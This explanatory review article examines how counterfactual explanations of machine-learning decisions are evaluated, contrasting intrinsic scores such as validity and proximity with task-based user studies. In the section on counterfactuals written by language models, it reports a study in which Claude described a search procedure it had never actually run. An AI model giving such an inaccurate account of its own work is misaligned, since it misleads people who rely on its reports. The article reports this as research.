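# Do Counterfactual Explanations Help People? Task-Based Evaluation Compared with Quality Scores

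## What counterfactual explanations are and what they are for

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input for which a machine-learning model gives a different, specified output. Comparing it with the original input helps to explain the original output. The model can be any program that has learned from examples to turn inputs into outputs, such as an application form into a credit decision or a scan into a diagnosis. Many other explanations list or highlight the parts of the input that counted most, and are meant to answer why the model decided as it did. A counterfactual addresses a different question, which *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) phrases as "what would need to change for the decision to be different?"

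Suppose a woman with an income of 42,000 applies for a loan and the bank's model rejects her application. The bank tells her, "You would have been approved with an income of 50,000." The original input, $x$, is her application. The target output, $y'$, is approval. The counterfactual, $x'$, is the same application with only the income changed to 50,000. The bank's statement is only about the model, and it could be true even if income had nothing to do with whether people repay.

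Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies explain automated decisions in this form, and used a loan example much like this one. They wrote during a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, obliges companies to explain such decisions. Part of the attraction was that a company could keep its algorithm secret and the applicant would not have to follow the workings of a network with millions of internal values.

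### Computing a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues treat the search for $x'$ as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's output for a candidate $x'$, so the first term is the squared difference between that output and the target. The second term, $d(x,x')$, is the distance between the candidate and the original. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, a program finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target, keeping the model fixed throughout.

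An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the bank's model uses only income, the score is income divided by 50,000, and the model approves applicants who score at least 1. The applicant scores 0.84, and we measure distance in units of 10,000. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty for missing the target score is so small that the program returns her actual income. At $\lambda = 25$ it returns 45,000, at 125 it returns 49,000, and at 1,250 it returns 49,900. The result approaches 50,000 but never reaches it, so somebody has to decide what counts as close enough and then check that the model actually approves the result.

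Later papers often put the weight on the distance term instead. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, minimise $\ell(h(x'),y') + C\cdot\theta(x',x)$, where $h$ is the model, $\ell$ is any penalty for missing the target and $\theta$ is any penalty for distance from the original. A large $C$ therefore has the effect of a small $\lambda$.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data:

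$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. Dividing by it puts income in pounds and age in years on a common scale. Summing absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to state in a sentence.

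The choice of distance strongly affects the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then asked what would have to differ for a student to get an average prediction. With squared distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, one student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of 8.4 and another's had −1.6. With the same students and network but the weighted distance above, every student's grade-point average stayed the same and the exam score changed instead.

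With images, the same kind of search can find a change to the pixels that flips the model's answer but that people barely notice. Computer scientists call these changes adversarial perturbations and mostly study them as attacks. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name". It solves the optimisation problem but explains nothing to a person looking at it. The equation includes a model, an input, a target and a distance, but no term for the person receiving the explanation or for what that person wants to do.

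### Purposes and their tests

Wachter and colleagues list three aims a person might have after an automated decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to get a better one next time. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, an essay on explainable AI (XAI), point out that these aims conflict. A loan applicant cannot become younger, so a counterfactual meant to help her get the loan should not change her age. But if the bank refused her because of her age, she needs to see that in order to contest the decision. The same conflict appears in the law-school example, where the counterfactuals for the two students labelled as black in the dataset changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. The change of race is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the predictions depend on race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual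 that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores race.

European law has since given weight to the first two aims. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judgment leaves the form of the explanation fairly open. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

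Researchers hope counterfactual explanations will do more than help the refused applicant. Five purposes matter most for evaluation, and each needs its own test.

| Purpose | What the person does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the subject matter | Judges new cases alone, with no model and no explanation in view | More correct answers |
| Predicting the model | Guesses the model's output for new inputs | More matches with the model, including where the model is wrong |
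| Catching the model's errors | Makes decisions with the model's advice in view | Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice |
| Reversing a decision | Takes the suggested step, or declines to | People take the step, and it benefits them |
| Improving the model | Edits the data or the model and retrains it | A more accurate, robust or fair model |

An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Suppose the bank's model refuses nearly all self-employed applicants, many of whom would have repaid. A trainee loan officer who studies the model's counterfactuals may learn to predict those refusals perfectly. That is a success if the aim was to predict the model, but it does harm if the aim was to teach lending, because the trainee has learned to turn away good customers. A developer could use the same counterfactuals to find and fix the fault, while a self-employed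 applicant gains little from them unless she can change her job.

Freiesleben and König conclude that, because there is no general standard for a correct explanation, a fair benchmark has to start from a purpose and measure how well each explanation serves it. They criticize researchers for instead defining formal properties, building a method to satisfy them, and then grading rival methods by the same properties. They also doubt that counterfactuals suit the vague goal of "understanding the model", since each one gives so little information about it. The refused applicant learns that earning 50,000 would have been enough for her, but not how the model treats somebody who earns 50,000 and has debts.

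### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers in language technology faced a similar problem decades earlier. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, separated intrinsic criteria, which concern a system's own objective, from extrinsic criteria, which concern its role in the setting it serves. For explanations, an intrinsic score is a number, such as the distance $d$, that a program computes from the explanation, the model and the data, with no user and no task. An extrinsic, or task-based, evaluation measures how well people do a task while or after using an explanation, compared with a control.

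Intrinsic and task-based evaluations can disagree. *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (Belz, 2009) collects examples from language technology. In one experiment, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data but made better diagnoses from the descriptions. Other experiments compared 15 text-generating systems on eight intrinsic measures and three measures of task performance. The intrinsic measures correlated strongly with one another, but their correlations with task performance were either negative or not significant. Agreement among intrinsic scores is therefore weak evidence that any of them tracks usefulness. Belz also counts people's quality ratings as intrinsic, but under the narrower definition above they fit neither category, because a rating involves a user but no task.

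Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three levels of evaluation that partly overlap with this distinction. In application-grounded evaluation, the highest level, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients or students sitting a test after using a homework-hint system. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline at this level, which is how much explanations written by people help with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, which costs less and allows larger samples. Kuhl and colleagues classify their experiment, a game in which players work out how to feed imaginary aliens, as human-grounded. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality.

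Functionally-grounded evaluation is intrinsic and application-grounded evaluation is extrinsic. The middle level includes both kinds. Some of its example tasks have right answers, but in another, people only choose between two explanations, which measures their preference and not their performance.

Intrinsic scores are still legitimate. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation in question, and Freiesleben and König largely agree. Most counterfactual methods lacked such validation when Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 of them in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* and found that only 21% had undergone any user test. Researchers also haven't settled which scores to compute. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* finds no clear guidelines beyond checking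 validity, which means checking whether the changed input produces the target output.

### The test known as counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation, one of the tasks at the middle level, has a misleading name, because researchers can use it to test any explanation, whether or not the explanation is a counterfactual. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to say what to change so that the model gives some other output. In Hase and Bansal's version (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020), the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the model's new output, which is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. The term now usually refers to this second version. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalises it with a mental model $h$ that the reader builds from one explained example. For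 a new input $x'$, $h(x')$ is the reader's prediction, or a blank if the explanation gives no basis for one.

Hase and Bansal's study includes both a counterfactual explanation method and a counterfactual simulation task. The method, Decision Boundary, is one of five they tested. It shows the reader a series of edits that turn the original input into a nearby version for which the model gives a different answer. Participants who received these explanations improved at counterfactual simulation by about 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11.6 points either way. The study tested 32 undergraduates across ten combinations of method and dataset, so this result is compatible with either a useful benefit or real harm.

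*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses "counterfactual" to describe a test input and includes no counterfactual explanations. A language model answers a question about a Wikipedia passage, and the counterfactual input is another question about the same passage, drawn at random. A second language model predicts the first one's answer to the new question, once without and once with an explanation of the original answer, and the score is the difference in accuracy. When the explanation was the step-by-step reasoning of the model Llama, exact matches with Llama's answers rose by 24.0 points, and exact matches with *other* models' answers rose by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage that would help in predicting any competent model, and a smaller part came from information about Llama. A good simulation score can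 mix two of the purposes in the table, learning the subject and predicting the model, unless the experimenter separates them. Hase and Bansal did so by balancing their test items between cases that the model got right and cases that it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer did not help.

### A general score for task performance

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give task-based evaluation a common form, which they also apply to language models standing in for people. For an explanation $\xi$ and a purpose $p$,

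$$M_p(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{(H,AI)\sim\rho}\bigl[\phi(\cdot^{+})\bigr]$$

$H$ is a person and $AI$ a model, drawn as a pair from a population $\rho$. The dot stands for whatever the explanation is supposed to improve, and the plus sign marks its state after the interaction. The function $\phi$ measures performance, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the population. In teaching, the thing to improve is the person:

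$$M_{ke}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{(H,AI)\sim\rho}\bigl[\phi(H^{+})\bigr],\qquad H^{+}=\mathrm{Teach}(H\mid AI,\xi)$$

The subscript stands for "knowledge extraction", their name for this purpose. Their example is a medical student's diagnostic accuracy after an AI has taught her with rule-based explanations. For model improvement, the plus sign goes on the model instead, and for catching errors, it goes on the person and model working as a team.

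The formula for reversing a decision is slightly different. It multiplies whether each person follows the advice (1 or 0) by the benefit if she does, then averages the results. If advice is worth 10,000 to each applicant but only one in five follows it, the average is 2,000. A more modest plan worth 4,000 that three in four follow scores higher, with an average of 3,000. Kenny and colleagues also include engagement, such as how often viewers take up a film recommendation. Their list omits predicting the model, but that would fit the same form, with $\phi$ as the share of outputs that the person predicts correctly.

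The teaching score measures how well people predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations, but not how much they improved. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 63% of outputs in the counterfactual test and about 70% in a test on new inputs. A score of 70% after an explanation therefore may or may not be an improvement. For this reason, Kenny and colleagues hold that the score is meaningful only in comparison with alternatives, which should include a control with no explanation. The control group needs to see the same examples and model outputs as the other participants, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the explanation what people learned from the examples.

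Whether an explanation helps also depends on who reads it. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), where the readers were language models, explanations from specially trained models helped weak readers predict behaviour but misled strong ones. Averaging over all readers would have hidden this difference.

Kenny and colleagues recommend reporting how explanations rank rather than their raw scores, partly because earlier research found that language models reproduce the ranking of human results better than their sizes. For experiments with people, the ranking alone is not enough. An explanation can rank first by half a point, and a teacher deciding whether to spend an hour of class time on counterfactuals needs to know how large the advantage is and how uncertain that estimate is.

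## What validity, proximity and plausibility scores measure

Most papers that propose a counterfactual method evaluate it by running it on a set of test cases and averaging several intrinsic scores. For example, suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt, both in thousands, and approves anyone with an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 20. The model rejects an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, written (40, 10), and a search program returns the counterfactual (50, 10).

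### The formulas

Validity is the share of counterfactuals for which the model really gives the target output. *FlowCF* (2026), which introduces a search method for tables that mix numbers and categories, computes it in essentially this way:

$$\text{Validity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=y'\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases to explain, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The bank's model approves (50, 10), so this counterfactual counts as 1. The score is meant to check that the explanation is true of the model.

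The next formulas follow Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, who computed seven widely used scores. Proximity is the distance between the original and the counterfactual, here the sum of the absolute changes to all features (the L1 distance):

$$\text{Proximity}(x,x')=\sum_{j}|x_j-x'_j|$$

In the example, the proximity score is 10. Researchers want this number to be small because a small change should be easier for the applicant to make and should show more precisely where the model's answer changes. Papers differ in the units and the distance measure they use. *FlowCF* rescales the numerical features and averages over them, while other papers use straight-line distance, so readers can't compare proximity scores across papers. As of 2021, Keane and colleagues knew of no user study showing which distance measure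 best matches people's sense of how far apart two cases are.

Sparsity is the number of features that changed:

$$\text{Sparsity}(x,x')=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\bigl[x_j\neq x'_j\bigr]$$

In the example only income changed, so sparsity is 1. A short list of changes is supposed to be easier for people to take in than a long one. Keane and colleagues found that researchers mostly justified this assumption by intuition, sometimes mentioning the limits of working memory. The few papers that recommended a number of changes gave figures ranging from one or two to 30.

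Computational plausibility has several formulas. A common one is closeness to the data, the mean distance from the counterfactual to its $k$ nearest neighbours among the training examples:

$$\text{Closeness}(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x'-x_{(i)}\rVert_1$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th nearest training example, and the double bars mean the same L1 distance as before. Liedeker and colleagues set $k$ to 5. If the five past applicants most like (50, 10) are at distances of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, closeness is 2.2. A low value is supposed to mean that the changed case is realistic.

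Finally, some researchers ask a second classifier, trained separately, whether it agrees. Liedeker and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the target output:

$$\text{OracleScore}(x')=P_1(y'\mid x')\cdot P_2(y'\mid x')$$

A high score should mean that the counterfactual does not depend on a quirk of one model. But the score is the product of the two models' probabilities, which measures their agreement only roughly. If both models give approval a probability of 0.6, both would approve the applicant, and the score is 0.36. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.45, the second would reject her, yet the score is higher, at 0.43. Two models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake.

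The formulas for validity, proximity and plausibility don't account for who reads the explanation. An experienced loan officer and a new trainee may learn very different things from the same counterfactual, but its scores are the same for both. Some programs let users specify, before the search begins, which features may change. The explanation then reflects the user's preferences, but the scores still don't measure whether it helped them.

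### Averages over the successes

Many search programs keep changing the input until the model's answer flips, and report a failure if it never does, so every counterfactual they return is valid. If researchers leave the failures out of the score, validity is 100% no matter how often the search fails.

Search methods can often fail to find a valid counterfactual. Liedeker and colleagues used a popular method on three datasets and got valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset, and 25 of 60 heart patients. They reported these figures and chose the explanations for their study from the valid counterfactuals. That was reasonable for comparing scores with ratings, but a heart patient using the same method would have had less than an even chance of getting a valid explanation.

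Failures also affect the other averages. *FlowCF* averages proximity and sparsity over valid counterfactuals only. *CONFEX* (2025), which proposes another search method, also excludes invalid counterfactuals from its other scores, though it flags any method with less than 90% validity. The distance to a counterfactual that doesn't work means little, so there is good reason to exclude it, but doing so favours methods that fail on the hard cases. Suppose that five rejected applicants need 5 more in income and another five need 20 more. A method that finds the closest counterfactual for all ten has an average distance of 12.5, while one that finds it only for the first five has an average of 5 and so gets a better proximity score.

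*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 14 methods on 18 datasets. T-CREx, which explains decisions for whole subgroups, rarely produced valid counterfactuals, but those it did produce were closer and more plausible than those of its rival GLANCE. AReS, which looks for one rule for the entire population, also produced closer counterfactuals than its rivals when it succeeded, but its validity was only 0.17 on a dataset of American incomes. Most methods that explain one case at a time reached perfect validity, so the score did little to distinguish them.

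### Valid, close and useless

Adversarial perturbations, the barely visible changes that flip a model's answer, score very well on validity and proximity. Suppose a model labels a photograph "sparrow", and a program shifts a few hundred pixels by one shade so that the label becomes "finch". A student of birds would see two photographs that look identical but have different labels. She would learn nothing about finches and might look for a visible difference that isn't there.

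This problem comes from the method itself. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares popular algorithms for producing counterfactual explanations with popular algorithms for producing adversarial attacks. It identifies conditions under which the two are equivalent and derives upper limits on how far apart their results can be.

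Keane and colleagues give an example with recordings of brain waves. One candidate explanation for a recording was a real recording from the other class, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. A program produced another with fewer changes and a distance of 3.88, but it did so by inserting a spike that made the signal unlike the real data. Keane and colleagues doubted that users would find either one plausible. The real recording is as realistic as possible, but it differs from the original in so many places that the reader can't tell which differences matter.

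*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that closeness matters more for explanations than for attacks. An attack that changes the input a little more than necessary still works, and may even work on more models. An explanation that changes more than necessary shows only that some change would have been enough. If the bank truthfully tells the applicant that she would have been approved with an income of 80, she may conclude that she needs 80 even if 50 would have been enough. The argument depends, however, on the distance measure reflecting what is relevant in the setting. A sum of pixel differences does not do so for the student of birds.

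The usual remedy is to require plausibility as well. A program might then have to return something that looks like a real finch, which would be a better picture for the student. But in *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to adversarial ones. They therefore distinguish plausibility, or fit to the real data, from faithfulness, or fit to what the model has learned. A developer who sees only the realistic finch will not find out that invisible noise would also have changed the label, which is the fault she most needs to know about. To address this, Altmeyer and colleagues generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when these look unlike real examples. This cut their measure of implausibility by up to 90% and made the models harder to attack.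 These results show improvements in the model and in an intrinsic score, but they do not show whether the explanations help a reader.

### Plausible data and what the reader knows

Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, find no agreed measure of plausibility. They argue that scores based on data density help to show only that some observed person could look like the counterfactual, not that a particular applicant could become that person. If a model uses ethnicity, members of smaller ethnic groups may also get worse explanations, because the data may be densest around the largest group.

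Their alternative uses records of the same people at two points in time. It compares the proposed change, $x'-x$, with changes that really happened:

$$L(x,x')=\min_{|I|=s}\;\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in I}\bigl\lVert (x'-x)-D_i\bigr\rVert$$

$D_i$ is the change in person $i$ between the two times, and $I$ picks out the $s$ people whose changes were most similar to the proposed one. A proposal to change profession and also spend longer in the current job would score badly because hardly anyone has done both, even though the resulting profile might be quite ordinary. This score is closer to what an applicant needs to know, but Asemota and Hooker acknowledge that the records do not show whether people made the changes on purpose. An applicant therefore may not be able to choose a change even if it is common.

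Psychological plausibility is separate from proximity and closeness to the data. Kuhl and colleagues review several definitions, including how easy a case is to imagine, how little it departs from reality and how well it fits what a person already knows. Readers can differ on the first and last of these. A loan officer who has worked only in a small farming town may find a high earner with large debts hard to believe, even if the bank's national data contain thousands of such people. Keane and colleagues mention a counterfactual house with 2.312 rooms, which no reader would accept, although it would score well on both proximity and closeness to the data because it lies very near a real house with two rooms.

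A reader may find a counterfactual entirely believable and learn nothing from it. The experienced loan officer finds (50, 10) plausible because she already knows that an income of 50 is enough, so she learns nothing new. The most useful case for teaching may be one that surprises her, but a program would need some record of what she already believes to find it. Later experiments directly tested whether learners do better with the closest counterfactuals or with computationally plausible ones.

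### Two sets with equal scores

In the model with two rules, people can learn different things from sets of counterfactuals with equal scores. Suppose a teacher can show a trainee one of two sets, each containing two counterfactuals.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| One example | (40, 10) → (50, 10) | (40, 10) → (50, 10) |
| Another example | (40, 15) → (50, 15) | (60, 30) → (60, 20) |
| Validity | 1 | 1 |
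| Average sparsity | 1 | 1 |
| Average proximity | 10 | 10 |

Two counterfactuals can also score the same on closeness to the data and agreement with a second classifier if past applicants are spread evenly across the whole range and the second model has learned the same rules as the first.

Set A shows only changes in income. A trainee who studies it may reasonably conclude that the model approves anyone with an income of at least 50. Set B also shows a rejected applicant with a high income whom the model would have approved with less debt, so a trainee can infer both the income rule and the debt rule. Both trainees then predict the model's decisions on four applicants without help.

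| Applicant | Model's decision | Trainee with an income rule (A) | Trainee with both rules (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 10) | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| (60, 30) | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| (40, 10) | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| (40, 30) | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Correct | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Two of these applicants also appear in the examples, so a trainee could get them right from memory. Replacing (60, 30) with (70, 40) and (40, 10) with (35, 5) gives the same result. Someone who rejected everybody would also get three of four right, so a real test would need more applicants whom the model approves.

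The sets differ in how their examples combine, which an average over single examples doesn't capture. Liedeker and colleagues include a diversity score, but it compares the features that change within one counterfactual, and here each counterfactual changes only one feature. A researcher could write a better formula, such as one that counts the different features that change across the whole set. It would favour Set B without involving any users.

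But it would rank Set B higher for every reader. Suppose the trainee has already read in the bank's handbook that debts over 20 lead to rejection. He can then get four out of four from Set A, because he only needs to learn the income rule. If he also needs to see a rule twice before he trusts it, Set A is better for him. A formula that uses only the examples, the model and the data can't rank Set B higher for one trainee and Set A higher for another.

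### The case for computing the scores

The scores are quick to compute, and anyone can reproduce them. In the CEL benchmark, methods took from under a second to about eight minutes to run. By comparison, Liedeker and colleagues collected ratings for 85 explanations from 167 participants, who typically spent 15 minutes each, or roughly 40 hours in total. A developer who changes the method has to collect new ratings.

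Scores computed in the same way also allow fair comparisons between methods. Furman and colleagues note that earlier studies used different data, models and definitions, so a method's apparent advantage could have come from the set-up. They tested every method on the same data splits and the same models, and no method scored best on every measure. Among methods that explain single cases, CADEX gave the closest counterfactuals and DiCE the sparsest, while PPCEF combined near-perfect validity with a good fit to the data. Furman and colleagues advise choosing a method according to the application. To do that, a developer needs to know how much an extra changed feature reduces users' understanding and whether more realism would make up for it, which a benchmark without users can't measure.

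The best argument for the scores is that validity screens out explanations whose suggested change would not alter the model's decision. If a bank wrongly tells an applicant that a certain higher income would have been enough, she may take on extra work, apply again and be refused again. The bank can prevent this by running the model once on the changed application. Asking users would be a poor substitute, because they don't have the model and can't tell a false explanation from a true one. They might well rate the false one higher because it calls for a smaller change.

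### Counterfactuals written by language models

Screening counterfactuals for validity matters most when they do not come from a search. People can ask a language model what would have changed its answer, and it will write a counterfactual for its own decision. This counterfactual is not guaranteed to be valid, so it may fail when tested.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* on a common data management task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, given the cameras "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750", a model should answer that they don't match, and a counterfactual might change "D850" to "D750". The study covered ten datasets and three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers applied each change a model proposed, asked the model again, and counted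 how often its answer flipped.

When language models changed whole fields of a record, such as a title or a price, their counterfactuals had a validity of between 0.63 and 0.81. Dedicated search methods, and hybrids that used the model's own explanation to narrow the search, scored between 0.82 and 1. One search method, CERTA, scored 1 on every dataset with every model. CERTA copies values from another record until the answer flips, so its perfect score is expected and not very informative. A score of 0.63 for a language model is a serious concern because it means that more than a third of the model's explanations are false.

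Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their explanations. Claude described a reasonable search, in which it changed the most important conflicting field first and stopped as soon as the predicted answer changed. But this search had not taken place, because Claude had written its answer and its counterfactual in a single response, without running again on the changed records.

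A language model can also get perfect validity in an unhelpful way. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four features, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. Each dataset contained every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 in all. The researchers asked the model about every combination, so they knew exactly which changes would flip its answer, and could calculate how much further than necessary each valid counterfactual went:

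$$\text{Excess distance}=d(x,x')-d(x,x^{*})$$

$x^{*}$ is the closest case that gets the other answer. A value of 1 would be the full width of the dataset.

When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 model achieved 100% validity on all three tasks. Its average excess distance was 0.16 for predicting incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest house in the dataset (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. That is enough to change the prediction, but a buyer or developer learns almost nothing from it about where the model's decision boundary lies.

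The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would flip their prediction. o3's excess distance fell to 0.02 or less, but its validity fell to around 40%. Across all seven models, average validity on the income task dropped from 97% to 36%. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals on this task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question, so inconsistent answers do not explain most of its failures.

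Either score alone would have been misleading here. The models scored almost perfectly on validity when asked for any counterfactual, and o3 scored almost perfectly on excess distance when asked for the smallest one, although Mayne and colleagues averaged that distance over valid counterfactuals only. Together, the scores showed that no model could reliably give an explanation that was both true and precise. Imperfect explanations can still be informative. In a separate study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves consistently helped an observer predict the models' behaviour.

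### Which scores are necessary

Researchers often defend intrinsic scores as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. This holds for validity when the reader wants to know about the model, because someone trying to predict the model's decisions, or to get one reversed, needs a true statement about it.

The claim is weaker when the reader wants to learn the subject. Suppose the bank's model wrongly rejects some good customers. A trainee could learn a lot about lending from a changed application that experienced officers would approve, even if the model still rejects it and it is therefore not a valid counterfactual. A valid counterfactual, on the other hand, can teach the trainee to make the same mistake as the model. In the study by Teofili and colleagues, the validity of CERTA's explanations was about the same whether the model's original answer was right or wrong, so high validity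 doesn't show that the answer is correct.

Proximity, sparsity and plausibility are not necessary for either purpose. The single counterfactual (40, 30) → (50, 20) changes two features by a total of 20, so it scores worse on both sparsity and proximity than anything in Set A. Yet a trainee who knows that it is the smallest change that works can infer both rules from it and get all four test cases right. A teacher might also begin with a large contrast, such as an income of 80, and only later show where the limit lies. Liedeker and colleagues found generally weak correlations between these scores and people's ratings, and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a user study in which explanations optimised for proximity and sparsity often did not match what people preferred.

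If researchers select the counterfactuals with the best scores before testing any on people, no trainee will see (40, 30) → (50, 20). It makes more sense to filter by validity where the purpose calls for it, and to report the other scores as descriptions of what people saw.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

In their 2021 survey, Keane and colleagues found user studies of any kind in only 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Many of these studies compared counterfactuals in general with no explanation at all. Only 7 of the 100 methods surveyed had been compared with another method in a user study, so there was almost no evidence from users about which method to choose.

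A newer count covers explainable AI as a whole. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers, of which 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included tests of their explanations with people. This is probably an underestimate, because the search missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

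Other counts are higher but still low. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should put foundations before new methods, used a language model to survey the literature and found that 11% of papers included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which doesn't require users. That survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The counts cover different papers and rely on different methods of identifying user studies, so they don't show whether the share has risen or fallen since 2021.

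The studies that do exist vary in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was obviously worse.

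## Studies that compare the scores with people's ratings

Researchers often justify intrinsic scores by assuming that people will find better-scoring explanations better. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for suggesting how to reverse a decision, grades the methods on proximity, sparsity and closeness to the data. It treats fewer changes as better because they are "cognitively and operationally simpler". A fairly easy way to test the assumption is to score a set of counterfactuals, ask people to rate the same set, and check whether the scores and ratings agree.

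### Seven scores and five questions

Liedeker and colleagues ran this test with 85 counterfactuals for predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. To get a varied sample, they grouped the available counterfactuals by score and drew some from every group. They recruited 167 participants online, who each rated 12 counterfactuals, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw the original and the changed case side by side in a table, with the changes highlighted. They then rated, on a four-point scale, whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into an overall rating.

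The seven scores were proximity, sparsity, closeness to the data, agreement with a second classifier, diversity, completeness and the trust score. Diversity measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another. Completeness measures how much the counterfactual changes the features that mattered most to the model's original output. The trust score is the counterfactual's distance from the nearest training examples of any other class, divided by its distance from the nearest examples of the class the model now predicts. For example, a changed loan application that the model now approves has a trust score of 3 if its distance is 6 from the nearest rejected applications and 2 from the nearest approved ones.

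Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating ($r = 0.307$). It accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings ($r^2 = 0.09$). The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

The correlations differed greatly between the datasets, which the pooled figures don't show. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficient detail and the overall rating (−0.38 to −0.64). In the obesity dataset, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several of the ratings (0.37 to 0.52). In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant. Pooling can cancel out correlations that have opposite signs in different datasets. A developer with a new dataset therefore has little basis for guessing which scores will correlate with users'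 ratings, or in which direction.

The direction of the correlations is uncertain for another reason. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if higher ratings are better. Their printed scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. Understandability had the lowest average of the five ratings, 1.87, which is the best result on the printed scale but would be the worst on a reversed one. If they did not reverse the scale, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms and gave slightly worse ratings to counterfactuals with high trust scores. Either way, the pooled correlations were weak and the pattern differed between datasets.

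### Combining the scores

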